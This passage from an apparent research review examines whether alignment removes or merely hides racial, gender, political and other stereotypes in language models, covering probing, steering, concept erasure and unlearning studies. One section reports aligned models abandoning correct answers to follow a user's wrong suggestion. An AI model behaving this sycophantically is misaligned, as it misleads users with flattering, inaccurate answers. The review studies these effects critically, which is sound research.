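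The results with names don't prove the colour interpretation either, because names make the racial subject obvious and so may trigger the safeguard that the ambiguous prompts fail to trigger. If so, the 38.5% measures the model's output after it has corrected for a stereotype it still has.

Alternatively, the racial meaning might be active enough to influence the answer but too weak to trigger a safeguard. Researchers could test this by ablating a race direction, computed from names, while the aligned model answers the ordinary implicit prompts. If the 91.4% comes only from colours, it should barely change. If it falls by more than it does when they ablate random directions, some racial meaning was contributing.

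Another test could use colour words that don't name races. If the model links "charcoal" with guilt and "ivory" with innocence about as often as it does "black" and "white", race wouldn't be needed to explain the links.

### Racial cues without colour words

Later evidence on the colour objection is mixed. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the word association test from Bai and colleagues on 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning before the answer. With reasoning, average bias on the scale from −1 to 1 fell from 0.589 to 0.181 in Claude Opus 4.1. It also fell from 0.413 in GPT-4.1 to 0.130 in o3, though these are separate OpenAI models. Bias barely changed in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

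Across the models, reasoning had its largest effect on the link between race and guilt, and its smallest on skin tone. Apsel and Jones suggest this is because skin-tone words such as "dark" and "light" have common meanings unrelated to people, whereas "Black" and "White" have few other meanings next to words about guilt. They also tested neutral words that tend to appear in good or bad contexts, such as "restore" and "cause", and found that reasoning didn't comparably reduce those associations. In GPT and Claude, at least, reasoning therefore seems to weaken associations that the model can identify as social stereotypes, rather than every learned connotation.

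This counts against explaining every such result by colour. It is also consistent with a model correcting the bias once it detects race, although the experiment didn't examine activations. But Llama 3.3, the model most closely related to those Sun and colleagues tested, scored 0.462 without reasoning and 0.461 with it. Llama may not detect the racial meaning even when it reasons first, or the reasoning prompt may not have worked well on it.

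The gap between explicit and implicit bias also appears in tests that don't rely on the ambiguous words "black" and "white". *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) indicates group membership through characteristics associated with a group instead of a label. Models that avoided stereotyped answers when the prompt named the group showed more bias when it used these cues. The bias was close to zero when the prompt contained enough information to answer the question. We can't tell from this result whether alignment widened the gap.

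The claim that alignment *raises* implicit bias has weaker support outside the original experiment. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) says that alignment reduces overt bias but does not appear to affect covert bias. The literature review in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* reports work in which extra preference optimisation reduced explicit bias but not implicit bias. Dialect is the closest comparison because it can signal race without mentioning colour. Barnhart and colleagues found that preference training left the pattern of dialect prejudice in Llama 3 8B mostly unchanged. Alignment may therefore increase Llama's bias on the black-and-white word lists without strengthening its stereotypes about Black people more generally.

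### What models do when they notice race

Sun and colleagues present greater awareness of race as a remedy. They compare the aligned model to people who try to be fair by ignoring race. Arnold and colleagues use a similar comparison for nearly the opposite behaviour, in which models notice a racial label and then disregard what the person has to offer.

In their experiment, a model has to work out which of two urns a coloured chip came from. Another participant reports the colour of a second chip, and the model estimates how reliable that person is. An estimate of 50% makes the report worthless, because it is as likely to be wrong as right. The researchers treat this estimate as a refusal to assess the person.

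At the widest gap, a model refused in this way for 46% of participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white. In one comparison where the participant was an elementary-school boy, the refusal rate was 77% if he was described as Black and 17% if he was described as white, while the rate for a participant with no description was 13%. When the models did make an assessment, they assessed Black participants as slightly more trustworthy.

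The cost of refusing depends on how much the model would otherwise have trusted the person. If *π* is the refusal rate and *d* is the average reliability that the model assigns when it does assess someone, then

loss of trust = *π* × (*d* − 0.5)

If *d* is 0.7 for both groups, a refusal rate of 46% would lower average trust by 0.092, and a rate of 9% would lower it by 0.018. An audit that dropped the refusals would find no difference between the groups.

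The models also reacted to particular words. They cited race when they declined to assess someone described as "Black", but not when the Spanish description was "negro", although neither word could reasonably mean a colour there. A safeguard can apparently miss a racial term even when its meaning is clear, so resolving ambiguity may not be enough.

Recognition didn't guarantee fair treatment either. When told to treat the descriptions as irrelevant, a model declined to assess most participants, including those with no description. When the researchers instead scored the models' trust against the truth over twelve rounds, the gap between Black and white participants with identical records fell below 0.02 by the last rounds in four of the five model configurations.

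## Does the pattern hold for other languages, images and biases?

Most of the experiments so far used English text and tested for gender or racial bias. Researchers have found parts of the same pattern in other languages, in images and in political text. But they have also found a group of biases that alignment strengthened in most of the models tested.

### Six kinds of stereotype in four languages

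*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) follows stereotypes through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. It uses MBBQ, a version of the BBQ benchmark with matching questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. The questions cover age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation.

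In one example, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab on a phone, and the question is who was uncomfortable using it. Llama answered "grandfather" in English, Spanish and Dutch, but correctly chose neither in Turkish. Given the added information that the grandson was struggling with the app, Llama still answered "grandfather" in Dutch.

The researchers took questions whose text contradicts the stereotype and added either the correct answer or the stereotyped one. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the whole text and trained a linear probe to tell the two versions apart. They scored each probe with macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives both classes equal weight and is about 0.5 at chance.

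The average score peaked at 0.845 in Llama, at layer 15 of 32, and at 0.894 in Qwen and 0.899 in Gemma, at layers 21 to 23. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance. In OLMo-7B, a model trained mainly on English, the peak score was 0.757 for English and an average of 0.556 for the other languages.

Scores in the three multilingual models varied more between social categories than between languages. They were highest for socioeconomic status and lowest for sexual orientation, where several combinations of model and language scored barely higher than they did with shuffled labels. For those combinations, there is little evidence that a linear probe can detect the stereotype.

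Probes could also have scored this high by detecting that an answer contradicts the text, because the stereotyped answer was wrong in every training pair. Adding questions whose text supports the stereotype would separate these two explanations, because the stereotyped answer would then be correct.

### Where the information affects the answer

The researchers next estimated how much each layer influences the answer. Ordinary activation patching needs a separate run for every patch, so they used a faster approximation called attribution patching. Let *m* be the model's preference for the correct option over its strongest competitor. The estimated effect of patching a layer is

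effect ≈ (gradient of *m*) · (*h*_clean − *h*_corrupted)

The gradient measures how much *m* would change for a small change in each entry of the activation. In one comparison, the clean text contained the sentence that settles the question and the corrupted text did not.

The estimated influence peaked at the last layer in all three models. The probe peaked earlier, by 53% of the network's depth in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen. Tumurchuluun and colleagues conclude that stereotype information is easiest to read well before the layers where it most strongly affects the output.

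Some of this distance may come from the method, because a small-change approximation is likely to work best in the last layer, which feeds the output almost directly, and worst in early layers. Comparing the peaks also hides an overlap. In Llama, probe scores began to rise around layer 8, and influence became detectable at layer 11, before the probe's peak at layer 15. In Qwen and Gemma, influence was detectable from layer 17, also before the probe's peak. The information therefore seems to start affecting the output while it is still becoming easier for the probe to read.

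### Removing individual features

The researchers then used four sets of sparse autoencoders to look for features that responded differently to the two possible answers, such as "grandfather" and "grandson". Of 139 selected features that already had labels, 123 matched the social category of the question, including features for pronouns, family roles and psychiatric conditions. However, a grandfather and a grandson differ in age, so this method would also select a feature that encodes age but no stereotype.

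The researchers tested each feature's effect by setting it alone to zero and measuring bias in English, Spanish and Dutch on SHADES, another multilingual collection of stereotypes. They counted an effect as stable across languages if its standard deviation was less than half its average size.

| Autoencoders | Model | Features active at once | Average change in bias | Features with stable effects across languages |
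|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | −0.0553 | 18% |
| Gemma-Scope | Gemma-2-9B | About 158 | −0.0156 | 6% |
| Llama-Multi | Llama-3.1-8B | About 10,827 | +0.0002 | 7% |
| Qwen-Multi | Qwen3-8B | About 26,893 | −0.0008 | 6% |

Removing a feature could raise bias as well as lower it. For disability, the average change in bias was +0.280 with Llama-Scope and −0.090 with Gemma-Scope. No feature in any set had a stable effect across social categories, so these models don't seem to have a general feature for stereotyping. Lu and Rimsky's bias vectors did overlap strongly across categories, but only in a chat model.

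The two Llama rows describe the same model, but the average effect is almost zero in one of them. When thousands of features are active, removing one may change very little. An autoencoder with only 50 active features may also rebuild the activation less accurately, and that error alone could change the bias score. The paper doesn't say whether its baseline included the rebuilding step, so some of the effect may come from the autoencoder and not from removing the feature.

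Tumurchuluun and colleagues didn't compare any model before and after alignment. The Llama and Gemma models appear from their names to be base models, so this suggests that stereotype information can be readable in several languages without alignment. The results can't show what alignment does to that information.

### Pictures of people whose gender isn't visible

Marin-Llobet and colleagues measured gender associations in images without training a probe. Models that read images divide a picture into patches and pass a vector for each patch through the same layers as the text. At each layer, the researchers:

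1. projected each patch's activation into the space of the model's word embeddings;
2. found the 20 nearest words in a list with equal numbers of female words, such as "mother", and male words, such as "father";
3. subtracted the share of male words from the share of female words;
4. averaged the 5% of patches with the strongest scores.

The result ranges from −1 (all male) to 1 (all female). When the researchers added a man or a woman to a picture of an empty kitchen, the signal appeared on that person and had the expected sign. Shuffling the gender labels on the words reduced the signal by 98%.

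They then showed four instruction-tuned models AI-generated pictures of workers in 15 occupations, with faces hidden or turned away. When asked what the person was doing, three models almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, described 80% of delivery drivers as men.

When the researchers asked for a guess, the models mostly answered "male". They guessed "male" for 88–97% of hairdressers, although 92% of US hairdressers are women, and for 33–58% of nurses. Makeup artists were the only occupation that all four models usually guessed to be female. The image generator may have drawn some figures with a typically male build, although a human checker discarded pictures with visible signs of gender. A small set of real photographs gave similar results, most clearly for construction workers.

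For some occupations, including florists and hairdressers, the middle layers leaned female while most guesses were male. Female scores fell towards the last layers, while male scores held steady or grew. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe this as a filter that suppresses only female signals.

A simpler explanation is that the late layers shift every score towards male, which would weaken female scores and strengthen male ones without changing the gap between nurses and firefighters. Layer-by-layer scores for pictures without people would help distinguish the two explanations. The researchers also point out that no occupation leaned male internally but female in the guesses. However, only nurses and makeup artists received mostly female guesses across the four models, so there were few chances to see that combination.

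The interventions give stronger evidence that the female signal influences the models' guesses, even for occupations they usually guess to be male. Ablating a gender direction from the image patches at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL reduced "female" guesses from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, though these figures come from only 20 pictures per occupation. For three occupations that the models usually guessed to be male, adding a female direction raised "female" guesses from about 22% to 100%, while a random vector of the same length had almost no effect.

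The base version of Qwen2-VL showed the late decline too, so alignment can't be the only cause. The pattern also depended on the type of input. When the researchers gave the aligned model the name of an occupation instead of a picture, the female signal for nurses, florists and librarians grew stronger towards the output.

### Political orientation

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with its Instruct version to find out what alignment does to partisan information. Meta aligned the Instruct version with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and rejection sampling (selecting the best of several generated answers for further training), but no reinforcement learning.

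Tam used a probe trained on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18 of the Instruct model, it separated Republican from Democratic tweets by 1.94 standard deviations. Tam then gave both versions of the model 84 sentence openings, such as "Abortion access in America should be" and "The best way to cook a steak is", and projected the resulting activations onto the probe's direction.

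The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253 (standard deviation 0.235). After alignment, they ranged from −0.011 to 0.388 (standard deviation 0.07). The text also became more neutral. For example, the base model continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation as if the organisation were writing, while the Instruct model called it a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

Steering produced a similar contrast. When Tam added a feature associated with attacks on Joe Biden, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model described their aims neutrally. Tam concludes that alignment left the partisan structure intact but cut its connection to the output.

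The measurements don't clearly support the word "intact". The standard deviation fell by about 70%, so the encoded difference *g* in the formula output bias ≈ *g* × *k* seems to have shrunk, as well as its effect *k*. Five features with recognisable political content were also inactive in the Instruct model on all 84 prompts. If alignment only blocked their effect on the output, they should still have been active. This inactivity is closer to what Sun and colleagues found for race in ambiguous word lists, where the model barely represented the concept. But these features were rarely active in the base model either, and the one for attacks on Biden was active on only the Heritage Foundation prompt.

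The narrowing may also have little to do with politics. Tam trained the probe only on the Instruct model and acknowledges that the base model's scores therefore can't be read as partisan. If the Instruct model received its prompts in chat format, they would all have ended with the same tokens, which could make its activations more alike on any subject. The Instruct model used 244 distinct autoencoder features across the 84 prompts, compared with 706 in the base model, so its activations seem to vary less in general. Measuring the spread along random directions would show whether the partisan direction narrowed more than others.

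In Tam's earlier work, pushing the Instruct model along the whole partisan direction did change the positions it took, so some connection to the output remains. The two features in the new experiment may have been too weak to have this effect.

### Biases that alignment strengthens

A model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly, then switch to a wrong answer when the user says it is probably right. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied seven misleading cues of this kind in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. Other cues included irrelevant facts, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fake earlier reply from the assistant.

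The researchers compared base and aligned (instruction-tuned) models from five families. They counted a model as having "flipped" on a question if it answered correctly without the cue but gave the cue's wrong answer with it, and as having "resisted" if it answered correctly both times. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 11 questions and resisted on 3,162, a flip rate of 0.3%. The aligned version flipped on 5,953 and resisted on 6,733, a rate of 47%. Gemma, Mistral and OLMo also flipped much more after alignment. Only Qwen2.5 flipped less, with its rate falling from 54% to 24%.

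For each cue, the researchers computed the mean difference in activations between questions where the aligned model flipped its answer and questions where it resisted the cue. Subtracting this direction restored the correct answer in 7–20% of flipped cases, while subtracting random directions restored it in fewer than 5%.

Most base models flipped too rarely to yield their own direction, so the researchers ran them on the same prompts and tested whether their activations predicted which questions would make the *aligned* model flip. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped case scores higher than a randomly chosen resisted one (0.5 is no better than guessing).

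| Cue | Aligned model | Base model | Base model, cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Average of five other cues | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

These averages leave out Qwen. In the other four families, the directions found in the base and aligned models were almost at right angles to each other, with average cosine similarities of 0.04 to 0.10. Gupta and colleagues conclude that alignment makes the signal three to five times as strong and changes its direction.

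The flipped and resisted prompts both contain the cue, so the probe doesn't test whether a model represents it. A base model could clearly represent that the user suggested C without containing information that predicts how another model will respond. The experiment is therefore better evidence that alignment taught the models to act on these cues than that it taught them to represent the cues.

In one model, OLMo-2, checkpoints show that this happened largely during supervised fine-tuning. Among questions the model could answer without the cue, the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. By then, the directions already had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with those in the final model, so preference training and later reinforcement learning changed them much less.

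Training on helpful conversations may teach a model to rely on what users say, including their mistakes, which would explain why these biases grow during alignment. The link between nurses and women, by contrast, is already common in the text that base models learn from. Qwen may be an exception because its developers used earlier aligned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. A base model trained this way may already have some of an aligned model's habits, which complicates any comparison between base and aligned models.

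### Are social biases harder to read?

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared social biases with three other kinds: errors of judgement, such as relying on an irrelevant number; sensitivity to how information is presented; and response habits, such as choosing the first option. They trained linear probes on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The probes were 93.9% accurate for social biases and between 98.2% and 99.8% accurate for the others. The best layer for social biases was layer 2 in Llama and layer 79 in Qwen, near opposite ends of their 80 layers.

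These probes separated prompts describing demographic information as often providing useful cues from prompts describing it as an unreliable predictor of individual behaviour, so they didn't measure stereotypes directly. A probe could do this from the wording alone, which would also explain why it worked so early in Llama. An earlier version of the experiment had an even clearer shortcut, because only one of the two prompts contained an instruction to avoid bias. The lower score for social biases may mean only that the two social instructions were slightly harder to tell apart.

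Steering also failed to isolate a social bias. It reduced biased responses by 26–32%, but steering along random directions worked almost as well (a 1.6% difference). A direction computed for one kind of bias reduced other kinds about as much. Huang and colleagues didn't test base models, so their results don't show what alignment changed.

### What recurs and what varies

Information related to bias is often easiest to read around the middle of the network, as it was for the multilingual stereotypes and the female associations in images. Gupta and colleagues found their strongest signals 55–74% of the way through the aligned models. A peak in the middle also appears in base models and for biases that alignment strengthens, so it isn't a sign of suppression. It probably reflects how these networks process their input in general.

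Alignment's effect depends on the bias. Alignment left the occupational associations in Qwen2-VL's middle layers mostly unchanged, narrowed the scores on Tam's partisan direction, and made most models more likely to follow misleading cues. The suppression account is most plausible for associations that a model learned in pretraining and later training discourages, and it doesn't fit tendencies that later training teaches.

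Results also differ between models. Alignment made Qwen2.5 less likely to follow misleading cues but made the other four models more likely to follow them, and steering along a race vector affected mortgage decisions differently in Gemma, Qwen and Llama. The measured size of an effect can also depend heavily on the tool, since two sets of autoencoders gave very different results for the same Llama model.

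## Can stereotype associations be erased instead of suppressed?

Ordinary alignment isn't designed to delete stereotypes, so it isn't surprising that many can still be detected inside the model afterwards. Researchers have built other methods that are meant to delete them, either by removing directions from a model's vectors or by retraining the model on stereotyped sentences and their opposites. Several of these methods bring measured bias close to zero, but researchers have run tests that could distinguish removal from suppression on only a few of them.

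### Three possible targets

Someone could try to remove the stereotype that nurses are women by deleting the model's information about gender, deleting the link between nurses and women, or preventing the model from using that link in a decision such as hiring.

Deleting a model's gender information would also delete the link between gender and occupation, but the model needs that information for other things. In "Maria drove Carlos to the airport because he was late", it has to use the fact that Carlos is usually a man's name to work out who was late. In "The nurse called the electrician because she was late", "she" could be either person, and a model that always picks the nurse is probably relying on a stereotype. We want to change the second answer and keep the first, but a model with no gender information would have to guess in both sentences.

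*Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (Haruna, 2026) reports a similar problem in CLIP models, which match images with text, after they were made to forget a whole demographic group. After one model had forgotten young women, it labelled a young woman's face "old female".

Blocking the link between gender and occupation only in hiring would not affect how the model handles pronouns, but the model could still make every nurse in its stories a woman. The link itself is therefore the best target. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) targets it directly with a method that reduces stereotypes in English text and in translation and is meant to keep factual cues about gender.

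### Removing what a linear probe can read

Concept erasure changes a model's vectors so that a classifier can no longer predict some property from them. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Researchers train a linear classifier to predict the property, remove the direction it uses from the vectors, and repeat both steps on the changed vectors until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common label. *Amnesic Probing* applied INLP to grammatical information in BERT.

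Ravfogel and colleagues tried to erase gender associations from word embeddings, using the 7,500 words that leaned most towards "he" and the 7,500 that leaned most towards "she". Before erasure, a linear classifier could tell the two sets apart perfectly. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man", reduced its accuracy to 80.7%. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) reduced it to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35.

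After erasure, a small neural network could still classify words by gender with 85.0% accuracy. The word vectors no longer clustered by gender, unlike those in Gonen and Goldberg's tests of earlier methods, but much of the bias remained in each profession's nearest neighbours. The correlation between a profession's original bias and the share of its neighbours with a gender bias fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

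*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the repeated training with a formula. It relies on a simple fact about linear predictors: their average score for women equals the score they would give to the women's average vector. If women and men have the same average vector, every linear predictor gives the two groups the same average score. The paper proves that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for linear erasure. Many changes would make the averages equal, and LEACE uses the one that moves the vectors least:

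1. Rescale the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, which is called whitening.
2. Remove the direction that is correlated with gender.
3. Undo the rescaling.

If μ is the overall average, *W* is the whitening step, *W*⁺ undoes it and *P* picks out the direction to remove, the result is

*x*′ = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − μ)

For a property with two values, LEACE removes only one direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had found that a single projection, using the difference between the two groups' averages, removed such a property from word embeddings about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the other words less.

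### What the guarantee covers

LEACE guarantees that no linear predictor can have a lower average loss than one that makes the same prediction for every example. This holds for any convex loss, including the one researchers normally use to train a linear probe. The guarantee covers only the data used to compute the erasure, so new examples may still leak some information.

LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose women's vectors lie at −1 or 1 along some direction, in equal numbers, and men's all lie at 0. Both groups average 0, so LEACE would leave this direction alone, but a classifier that measures the distance from 0 could tell the groups apart every time. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they could in principle do the same. The LEACE paper conjectures that blocking every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors is infeasible unless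 one knows in detail how the data arose.

Even a linear classifier may succeed within a single occupation. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of nurses and electricians, 90% of the nurses are women and 90% of the electricians are men. After erasure, their average values along one direction might be:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Electricians | −1.8 | −0.2 |

The average for all women is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0, and the average for all men is also 0, so the guarantee holds. But anyone who looks only at the nurses can still separate the women from the men.

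He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable when the property to erase is associated with the task. If a linear classifier can still predict occupation, then one must also be able to predict gender, either across the whole dataset or within at least one occupation. They tested LEACE on image vectors from four vision models, using 85 pairs of attributes. In all four models, they found that the erased attribute could still be predicted within groups, which an audit that trains one probe on the whole dataset would miss.

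### The cost of erasure on biographies

Early studies measured how much erasure hurt performance by using a classifier to predict people's professions from BERT's vectors for a dataset of short biographies. To measure bias, they compared how often the classifier correctly identified the women and the men in each profession. If it identified 90% of female nurses and 70% of male nurses as nurses, the gap would be 0.20. The table combines the gaps for all professions into one number.

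| Method | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 80.9 | 75.2 | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| LEACE | 79.3 | 77.3 | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| LEACE, classifier refitted | 79.3 | 78.1 | 0.198 | 0.158 |

LEACE reduced accuracy less than INLP did, but refitting the profession classifier on the erased vectors brought back most of the gap. The new classifier must have used differences that the erasure left behind. After INLP, the gap stayed low even though Ravfogel and colleagues also refitted their classifier. This may be because they trained each round's gender probe on people from one profession, which also removed gender differences within professions.

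These experiments erased information about people's actual gender, not a stereotype, and changed only the last layer's vectors. Erasing a property from the whole network can harm its predictions much more. *LEACE* removed linear information about parts of speech from every layer of Llama 7B, which raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random directions left the error at 0.69. The paper didn't test this with stereotypes.

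*Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2023) presents a method that works without labels for each person's group, which are often sensitive or unavailable. The method infers these labels from the vectors. When the protected property is closely related to the main task, it might erase information about the task instead, such as whether someone is a nurse or an electrician.

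### Training a model to unlearn stereotypes

Unlearning changes a model's weights so that it stops producing certain content. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, adapted it to stereotypes with a method called BiasUnlearn. Their goal is for a neutral word *w* to be equally likely in two contexts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that differ only in the group they mention:

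*p*(*w*|*x*₁) = *p*(*w*|*x*₂)

The training has three parts. The first makes stereotyped sentences less likely, using the loss

−(2/β) log σ(−β log[π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)])

The first part resembles the DPO loss without the preferred answer. The second part makes counter-stereotyped versions of the same sentences more likely. The third part is a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions on unrelated text close to the original ones.

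Liu and colleagues trained and tested the models on separate parts of StereoSet, a benchmark of paired sentences about gender, profession, race and religion. The stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference. A language score measures how often the model gives meaningful sentences a higher probability than irrelevant ones.

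| Model | Stereotype score before | Stereotype score after | Change in language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 62.74 | 50.83 | −0.20 |
| GPT-2 large | 64.26 | 50.62 | −0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.19 | 49.92 | −1.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.69 | 51.71 | −0.40 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 65.23 | 49.18 | −0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 66.04 | 48.42 | −0.03 |

Before unlearning, the instruction-tuned models had almost the same stereotype scores as their base models. Liu and colleagues added the weight changes they had trained on base Llama to the instruction-tuned version, and its score fell from 66.04 to 50.75 without further training. They infer that the biases form during pretraining and persist through fine-tuning. The transfer suggests that both versions compute these preferences similarly.

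However, a score near 50 doesn't mean the associations are gone. A model that strongly favoured the stereotype in half the pairs and its opposite in the other half would also score 50. Reporting the size of the preference in each pair would show whether the training had weakened the associations or only balanced them out.

### Reversing the bias

Training against a stereotype can push a model past neutrality, leaving it biased toward the opposite stereotype. BiasUnlearn has two safeguards against this. It adds some counter-stereotyped sentences to the set the model is trained to forget, and when the score for one kind of bias falls below 50, which is neutral, it swaps the two training sets for that kind. Without the added sentences, GPT-2 large had a stereotype score of 44.72 after 1,000 steps, compared with 53.73 for the full method.

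Liu and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on the same data with supervised fine-tuning and with DPO. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the bias less, perhaps because half of its examples were stereotyped. DPO kept lowering the score as training continued, so they would have had to stop it at the right moment to avoid reversing the bias. If the counter-stereotype is always the preferred answer, DPO's loss keeps falling as the model favours it more, even after the score drops below the target of 50.

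The safeguards don't always work on other data. *WarBias* (2026) tested BiasUnlearn and another unlearning method on stereotypes about veterans and people displaced within Ukraine. No test claim appeared in the training data, even in paraphrase. Most of the adapters trained in Ukrainian overcorrected, with stereotype scores of 20–35%.

The effect therefore extended to claims that the models hadn't seen in training, so they didn't only memorise sentences. But a model with no association between veterans and a trait should score about 50, so a score of 25 suggests that it learned a new preference, perhaps a general one for flattering sentences about these groups.

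### A comparison with the opposite result

*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning worked far better than DPO at getting Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to complete sentences such as "The nurse was" with at least one word about assertiveness, such as "confident", and one about care, such as "supportive". Mahesh wanted both kinds of word because stereotyped descriptions tend to give men the first and women the second.

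After supervised fine-tuning on 750 balanced sentences, 99.87% of completions contained both kinds of word, compared with about 4.5% after DPO on 750 pairs of balanced and unbalanced sentences. Mahesh concludes that preference training can't teach a two-part requirement, because it conveys only which of two answers is better.

That conclusion seems too strong. About 66% of the completions after DPO contained neither kind of word. The rejected sentences were unbalanced ones, such as one calling someone "ambitious and driven", so the pairs may have done little to train the model to favor balanced sentences over sentences with no trait words. DPO also used a learning rate four times lower. Half of the supervised data in Liu and colleagues' comparison was stereotyped, whereas Mahesh used only sentences he wanted the model to imitate. The choice of data may explain the opposite results better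 than the choice of algorithm.

Mahesh also applied INLP to Llama 3.1 8B, and 95% of the completions then contained no trait words. He takes this as a sign that INLP destroys legitimate descriptions along with stereotypes. But three other models that he prompted without modifying them, including GPT-4o, left out the trait words in 80–87% of cases. Without results for the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B, we can't tell how much of the 95% came from INLP.

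He found the INLP directions from only 39 pairs of gendered words, so some may have had little to do with gender. He also removed them just before the model generated each word, so any link between nurses and women in the earlier layers remained. The supervised model may have kept the link too, since a model can describe every nurse as "confident and caring" and still associate nurses with women.

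### Editing individual neurons

Switching off a few neurons seems to be a poor way to remove a stereotype from models that generate text. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) looked for neurons in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 that responded very differently to stereotyped and other text. Switching off a single neuron reduced the probability of stereotyped text by at most 0.03%. Switching off groups of neurons improved a combined score for bias and language ability, but the researchers concluded that other parts of the network carry much of the same information.

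*Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) had more success with BERT-type models. Setting selected neurons to zero made the models less confident in stereotyped continuations, with little loss on software-engineering tasks. This changed the models' output, but the stereotype could still be readable from the remaining neurons.

### Does an unlearned association come back?

If a little further training on unrelated text restores a stereotype, the model had probably kept most of what it needed to produce that stereotype. Researchers have run this test mainly on facts and passages of text. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel could reproduce parts of it after fine-tuning on newly written descriptions of the characters. In another experiment, training on subjects such as chemistry restored business knowledge that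 had been unlearned.

*BLUR* (2025) found that models recovered more unlearned knowledge when the text they were later trained on overlapped more with the unlearned material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* points to similar sentence structure as the main cause. If the same is true of stereotypes, training a model on harmless sentences structured like those in StereoSet might bring the stereotypes back.

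BiasUnlearn could be vulnerable because it uses negative preference optimisation as its forgetting loss. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that losses of this type can make a model less likely to express knowledge while leaving intact the structure that produces it. However, the theory covers only knowledge gained in fine-tuning, and most stereotypes come from pretraining.

Some unlearning methods resist relearning better than others. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model trained with a variant of negative preference optimisation designed to prevent relearning still recovered to 58% on a measure of the forgotten facts, while a model trained with the paper's own method recovered little. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) added a training stage after unlearning, which reduced recovery even when later training could change every weight.

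The closest evidence on stereotypes comes from *RobustDebias* (2026), where bias scores in BERT-type models stayed fairly stable through several phases of fine-tuning, including on much larger datasets. But RobustDebias is a fine-tuning method, and if it was used in every phase, the result doesn't show whether the scores would stay stable under ordinary training afterwards.

Liu and colleagues predict that models fine-tuned from a debiased base model will be "essentially unbiased". Their transfer experiment doesn't test this, because they added the weight changes after fine-tuning. Testing it would require running BiasUnlearn on a base model, putting that model through ordinary instruction tuning, and measuring the bias again.

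New training text can also teach a stereotype to a model that never learned it, so a good control would be such a model, for example one pretrained on text with the gendered words swapped. If the unlearned model picks up the stereotype from far fewer examples than the control does, some of the stereotype had survived the unlearning.

### Four tests of removal

Low bias on a benchmark can't prove that stereotype associations have been removed. In *Acmite*, Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that reduces gender bias and switched it on only when a prompt resembled a known stereotype. They used the original model for all other prompts. The system did well on bias tests, but it can't have removed any associations, because the original weights never changed.

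Stronger evidence would come from four tests:

- New probes fail. Researchers train them after the intervention, use nonlinear as well as linear ones, and look within occupations as well as across them.
- The association doesn't return after brief training on unrelated text.
- It has no effect on unfamiliar tasks, such as assigning workshops to Julia and Ben or writing bedtime stories.
- The model's other abilities survive, including its use of factual gender to resolve pronouns.

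| Method | New probes | Further training | Unfamiliar tasks | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear ones fail, but a small network reads 85.0% | Gap stays low after refitting a classifier | Not reported for chatbots | Profession accuracy falls 5.7 points |
| LEACE | Linear ones fail on the fitting data | Most of the gap returns after refitting a classifier | Not reported | Profession accuracy falls 2.0 points |
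| BiasUnlearn | Not reported | Not reported | Near-neutral on a second benchmark, but can overshoot | Small changes on most tests |
| Mahesh's supervised fine-tuning | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Fluency similar to two of the prompted models |

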